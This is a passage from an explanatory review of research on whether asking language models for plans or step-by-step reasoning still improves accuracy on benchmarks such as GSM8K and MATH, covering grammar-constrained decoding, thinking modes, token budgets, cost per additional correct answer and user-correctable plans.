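Across all nine, CRANE scored 2 to 10 points higher than chain-of-thought and 3 to 18 points higher than the strict grammar. It used 1 to 24 more tokens per response than chain-of-thought. On a second task, translating arguments into formal logic, Llama-3.1 8B scored 32.0% with chain-of-thought, 39.4% with a grammar applied throughout and 46.3% with CRANE. The grammar for that task allowed reasoning in comments, which may be why applying it throughout still beat chain-of-thought.

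Like the trigger method, CRANE needs access to the model's token probabilities. The model must also use the brackets correctly, and for that it needs instructions and solved examples in the prompt. Because the mask also applies to intermediate formulas, a grammar that lacks an operation can still interfere with the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues point out that CRANE's grammar had no function for rounding.

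They report much higher scores for their own method on the same task, including 59% for Llama-3.1 8B compared with CRANE's 33%. But they marked their formulas by hand and accepted different forms of rounding and division, while CRANE's published scores come from an automatic check of whether two formulas are equivalent. Some of the 26-point gap may therefore come from the difference in marking.

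## Is it still worth asking current models for a plan?

Asking current models for a plan is usually not worthwhile for accuracy alone. They reason in writing on mathematics without being asked, and many do so in a trace before the visible answer, so a requested plan often repeats this work. The strongest models also get so few GSM8K questions wrong that a plan can improve their scores very little. A plan can still be useful if it saves tokens or lets a person correct the model early.

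### When the plan comes too late

A reasoning model writes a trace before its response. For the problem about Grace and Alex, it might use the trace to work out that Alex weighs 498 pounds, add the two weights and check the sum. If the prompt asks for a plan and then a solution, the model writes both after the trace, when the answer, 623, is already in its context. The plan then describes a finished solution, and has little more influence on the answer than the justifications that Sin and colleagues had models write after answering.

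Asking for a plan can still have an effect, because the model reads the request before starting its reasoning trace. But the model may not plan where the user wants it to. In *PLANTAIN*, Liang, Berant and colleagues (2025) wanted models to show a plan before doing most of their reasoning. When the researchers only changed the instructions, the models often put the plan inside the trace and answered as usual, so the researchers had to train the models to show the plan first.

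Instructions about the visible answer can also shorten the reasoning trace. When Sin and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer without reasoning, its trace was empty on 78% of the questions from AMC 8, a school mathematics competition, even though thinking was switched on.

### Step-by-step prompts for models that already reason

A group at the Wharton School tested step-by-step prompts in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025). They asked each graduate-level science question many times to measure consistency as well as average accuracy. For non-reasoning models, the prompt usually raised average accuracy a little but made the answers more variable, and it sometimes caused errors on questions the models otherwise got right. Reasoning models gained little or nothing and took longer to respond. *QuantumBench* (2025) reports mostly small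 gains for ten non-reasoning models on quantum science questions, at a higher cost.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts on GSM8K using three older models. The last column gives each model's best score with worked examples from GSM8K's training set.

| Model | Free response | "Let's think step by step" | Worked examples |
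|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B, trained for mathematics | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

The step-by-step prompt added 2.3 points for the two models that are better at mathematics and 14.1 for Llama. Llama sometimes gives an answer before its reasoning. On a problem about mixing drinks, it answered 16 litres, then worked out the correct 15, but gave 16 again as its final answer.

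In the study by Orogat and colleagues, Llama started from a similar score without a plan, and a free-form plan raised it only to 71.9%. One sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning probably helps this model more than a plan, although the two studies used different prompts.

Worked examples lowered Mathstral's accuracy by almost 10 points, which Pushkin and colleagues attribute to the model having to imitate an unfamiliar style. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) also reports that examples no longer improve the reasoning of recent strong models on GSM8K and MATH, and mainly show them how to format the answer.

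Some evidence, however, suggests that prompting still helps. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), step-by-step prompts improved the mathematical performance of reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in most cases. The larger models gained little on simple problems but a lot on complex ones. The prompts also limited overly long reasoning traces, which may be partly why they helped.

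### Thinking switched on and off

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models with the reasoning trace on, with it off, and with it off plus the instruction "Think step by step." The table shows the percent accuracy of three of these models under the three conditions, in that order.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0 / 89.9 / 90.1 | 55.3 / 69.1 / 68.6 | 72.2 / 64.9 / 70.3 |
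| Qwen3-32B | 93.1 / 93.4 / 94.2 | 59.1 / 72.3 / 72.5 | 81.5 / 71.3 / 75.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.2 / 95.3 / 95.6 | 73.3 / 75.9 / 74.9 | 83.3 / 75.4 / 78.9 |

With the trace off, asking these models to reason step by step helped where they would otherwise have skipped the reasoning. On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, they gave a bare answer 69% to 100% of the time without the instruction, and adding it raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5.4 points. They never gave a bare answer to a GSM8K or MATH question, and there the instruction changed accuracy by at most 1 point.

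The low MATH scores with the thinking trace on are poor evidence that thinking makes models worse at math. The two smaller models could write only 4,096 tokens in that condition, and a long trace can use them all up before the model gives an answer.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured this problem with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. With a limit of 512 tokens for the whole response, the model scored 93.1% with the trace off and 56.9% with it on. It finished only 37.4% of its responses with the trace on. Those were 99.0% correct, and the unfinished ones were 31.8% correct:

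0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

A visible plan counts toward the same token limit as the trace. Raising that limit would not bring accuracy to 99%, because the responses that finish early are mostly to easier questions. The model became as accurate with the trace on as with it off only at a limit of 2,048 tokens, where it used an average of 744 tokens with the trace and 153 without. A larger model from the same family, with 27 billion parameters, still did worse with the trace on at a limit of 4,096 tokens, scoring 87.5% against 98.0% with it off.

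The effect of thinking varies on other tasks too. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on letters and strings, Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking when the prompt contained one example. Gemma4-31B did equally well with or without thinking on four tasks where its scores were almost perfect.

Most current models still need written steps for mathematics, but they no longer need a prompt to write them. With GPT-5.4's built-in reasoning off, Lei and colleagues told it to give only the final answer. It followed the instruction on almost every question, and its accuracy fell by 22.7 points on GSM8K and 28.5 on MATH, but changed by only 0.1 on MMLU. Qwen3-32B mostly followed the instruction on GSM8K, and its accuracy fell from 93.4% to 44.4%. Qwen3-4B did not follow it on any GSM8K question, and its accuracy stayed at 90.0%.

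These experiments tested requests for steps rather than plans. The most direct evidence on plans for current models is still the study by Orogat and colleagues, where neither kind of plan produced a meaningful gain for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.

### How much accuracy is left to gain

Claude Opus 5 scored 97.7% on GSM8K without a plan, so no method can add more than 2.3 points. That is about 30 of the 1,319 questions, and some of those may have wrong reference answers. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) reports label errors throughout popular benchmarks and provides versions of fifteen of them, including GSM8K, revised to remove mistakes and ambiguity.

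Suppose 15 of Claude's 30 errors came from wrong reference answers. Planning could then correct at most the other 15, which would raise accuracy by 1.1 points. If it corrected a third of those, accuracy would rise by 0.4 points, which is no larger than the standard error of the score. But not every remaining error is a labelling mistake, since the leading models of early 2025 still failed some elementary word problems in the corrected benchmarks.

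Contamination is a separate problem that makes reasoning and planning look less useful than they are, because answers memorised in training help most when the model answers directly. Lei and colleagues cite a test for contamination by Lan and colleagues that stops a model from writing out its reasoning. If the model still solves a long problem, it may have memorised the answer. This test becomes less reliable as models get better at solving such problems without writing out the steps.

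Altered or new questions are a better check for memorisation than GSM8K itself. Step-by-step reasoning kept most of its benefit when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in GSM8K questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 97% without written reasoning on GSM1k, which uses new questions. Memorised GSM8K answers can't explain that score, so high scores that leave little room for improvement mostly reflect real ability.

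Claude Opus 5 scored 90.7% on CommonsenseQA without a plan, which seems to leave more room for improvement. But some of the questions have more than one defensible option, and a plan can't help the model work out which one the question's writers preferred. A useful test of planning for the strongest models would need harder problems with carefully checked answers.

### The cost of one more correct answer

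A plan costs tokens and time on every question, including those the model would have got right anyway. A simple way to compare the cost with the benefit is

cost per additional correct answer = extra cost per question / gain in accuracy

Ghoshal and Al-Bustami (2026), in *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?*, provide numbers for an example. They compared a single answer from GPT-4o with a procedure in which it planned, looked up facts in a database and revised its plan if necessary. On questions about events, accuracy rose from 47.5% to 67.5%, and the average time rose from about 8 seconds to 317. The extra cost is 309 seconds per question, and the gain is 0.20 correct answers per question:

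309 / 0.20 = 1,545 seconds

Each additional correct answer therefore took almost 26 minutes of extra computing time. That may be acceptable for a research report, but not for a voice assistant.

The single answer had no access to the database, so the example shows the cost of the whole system rather than of planning alone. The accuracies come from only 40 questions, 20 of which the researchers had used to tune the system. On a second task, writing persuasive replies to online posts, planning with web search lowered GPT-4o's score from 70% to 40% and GPT-4o mini's from 75% to 50%. The score measured how many words a reply shared with human-written replies, so good arguments in different words may have scored low.

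The same calculation works for tokens. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 53.0% with thinking off and 77.1% with it on, and used 6,785 more tokens per question with thinking on. That is 6,785 / 0.241, or about 28,000 extra tokens per additional correct answer. The paper's figure of 281 tokens per percentage point is much lower because it counts the extra tokens for only one question. Gaining one point means one more correct answer in 100 questions, and the model uses extra tokens on all 100.

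The more questions a model already answers correctly, the more plans it has to write for each additional correct answer. Claude Opus 5 gets 2.3% of GSM8K questions wrong, so even if a plan fixed every one of those errors, the model would have to write about 43 plans for each additional correct answer (1 / 0.023). Free-form plans also made the model take 2.7 times as long in Orogat and colleagues' test.

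### When the budget is too small for a plan

Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, looked for the point at which extra structure becomes worthwhile. They tested GPT-5.4 mini on 1,000 questions that require calculations from financial reports. One system searched the report and answered in a single call to the model. The other first planned what to search for, then answered, and a program checked the sources and arithmetic. With a larger budget, the second system could also write several answers and repair mistakes.

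The researchers tested 14 budgets. Each output token counted as one token and each input token as 0.17, to reflect the difference in price.

| Token budget | Single call | Planning and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 250 or 500 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 18.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24.0% |
| 42,000 | about 40% | about 44% |

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the planning call used so many that the system almost never wrote an answer. With 1,500 tokens, it had room for both the plan and the answer. Of the 122 questions that only one method solved at that budget, the planning system solved 78 and the single call solved 44. This gives a McNemar statistic of 34² / 122 = 9.5, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

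The experiment doesn't test the plan separately from the checks, but the 3.4-point gain at 1,500 tokens probably came from the plan, which chose what to search for. With that budget, the system could write only one answer and couldn't repair it, so the checker could reject a wrong answer but not replace it with a right one. GSM8K questions already contain all the information needed to answer them, so planning what to search for wouldn't help there.

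The comparison is less fair at large budgets because the extra tokens could be used to include more of the report in the single call's input, but its output was still one answer of at most 256 tokens. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one would be a stronger alternative, since that helped far more than planning did in Wang and colleagues' tests on GSM8K.

### Plans that control effort

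A plan can also help a reasoning model avoid wasting tokens. In Lin, Zeng and colleagues' *Plan and Budget* (2026), a small model breaks a question into sub-questions and estimates how hard each one is. The method then divides a token budget among them, and the main model answers each within its share.

The method rests on a simple model of uncertainty. After the model spends b tokens on a sub-question, the remaining uncertainty is

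c / b^β + a constant

Here c is the uncertainty that reasoning can remove, β describes how quickly that uncertainty falls, and the constant is the ambiguity that reasoning can't resolve. If β is 1 for every sub-question, the best division gives each one tokens in proportion to the square root of its c. With 600 tokens and two sub-questions whose values of c are 4 and 1, the first gets 400 tokens and the second gets 200.

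Nobody knows c or β in advance, so Lin and colleagues give more tokens to the early sub-questions. They assume that understanding the problem and choosing a strategy involve the most uncertainty.

The E³ metric measures efficiency as A² / T, where A is average accuracy and T is the average number of tokens. Squaring the accuracy prevents a method from scoring well just by giving short, wrong answers. For example, a method with 80% accuracy and 1,000 tokens scores 6.4, while one with 40% accuracy and 400 tokens scores 4, even though it produces more correct answers per token.

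The paper reports accuracy gains of up to 70%, token savings of up to 39% and efficiency gains of up to 193.8% across four reasoning models and three types of task, including mathematics. These are the best cases, not averages. The efficiency figure matches one model's rise from 0.16 to 0.47 on tasks that require planning a series of actions, so it is weak evidence about mathematics. The method also combines a plan with token limits, and these figures don't separate their effects.

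### Plans that a user can correct

Liang and colleagues' method, PLANTAIN, shows the user a plan before the model does most of its reasoning. They trained Qwen3 models on 125 examples that alternate between hidden reasoning and visible text, then used reinforcement learning. A response earned a reward only if its parts came in the right order, and it earned more for code that passed its tests and for a helpful outline.

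A user can reject the plan, and the model then writes a different one. In the experiments, a language model played the user. It saw the question and the plan but not the hidden reasoning. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with two limits on the response.

| Method | Accuracy, 4,096 tokens | Accuracy, 8,192 tokens | Hidden tokens before the first visible text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, then answer | 83.0% | 88.2% | 1,587 |
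| Show a plan first | 85.2% | 88.8% | 625 |
| Show a plan first, rewrite it if rejected | 89.4% | 89.6% | 611 |

The last column is for the lower limit. Showing a plan first cut the wait for visible text by about 60%. The paper's text gives a higher starting figure, 2,106 tokens, which would make the reduction about 70%.

The gain in accuracy depends on the token limit. Showing and correcting plans scored 6.4 points higher than reasoning and then answering with a limit of 4,096 tokens, but only 1.4 points higher with 8,192. The overall improvement of about 6%, an average over several benchmarks, also shrinks at the higher limit. Much of the advantage at the lower limit probably comes from finishing within it, since the ordinary model often kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

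Training may account for some of the rest, because the ordinary model received none. The paper is also unclear about what the training included. It describes the training data as exclusively code in one place, but lists MATH-500 among the training datasets in another.

The simulated user rejected 120 of the 500 first plans on MATH-500 and accepted the first rewrite in 60.8% of those cases. Liang and colleagues did not test their method with real users, who might do worse on competition mathematics, where judging a plan can be almost as hard as solving the problem. Users might do better when the request is ambiguous, because they know what they meant. If someone asks for a three-day trip and the plan covers a week, the mistake is obvious before the model books anything.

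An early plan can be useful even if it never raises a benchmark score. A person can approve an agent's steps before it deletes files or spends money, and software can assign the steps to different tools. For these uses, the plan has to match what the model then does. A plan written after a long hidden reasoning trace may be easy to read but still omit the assumption that led to the wrong answer.
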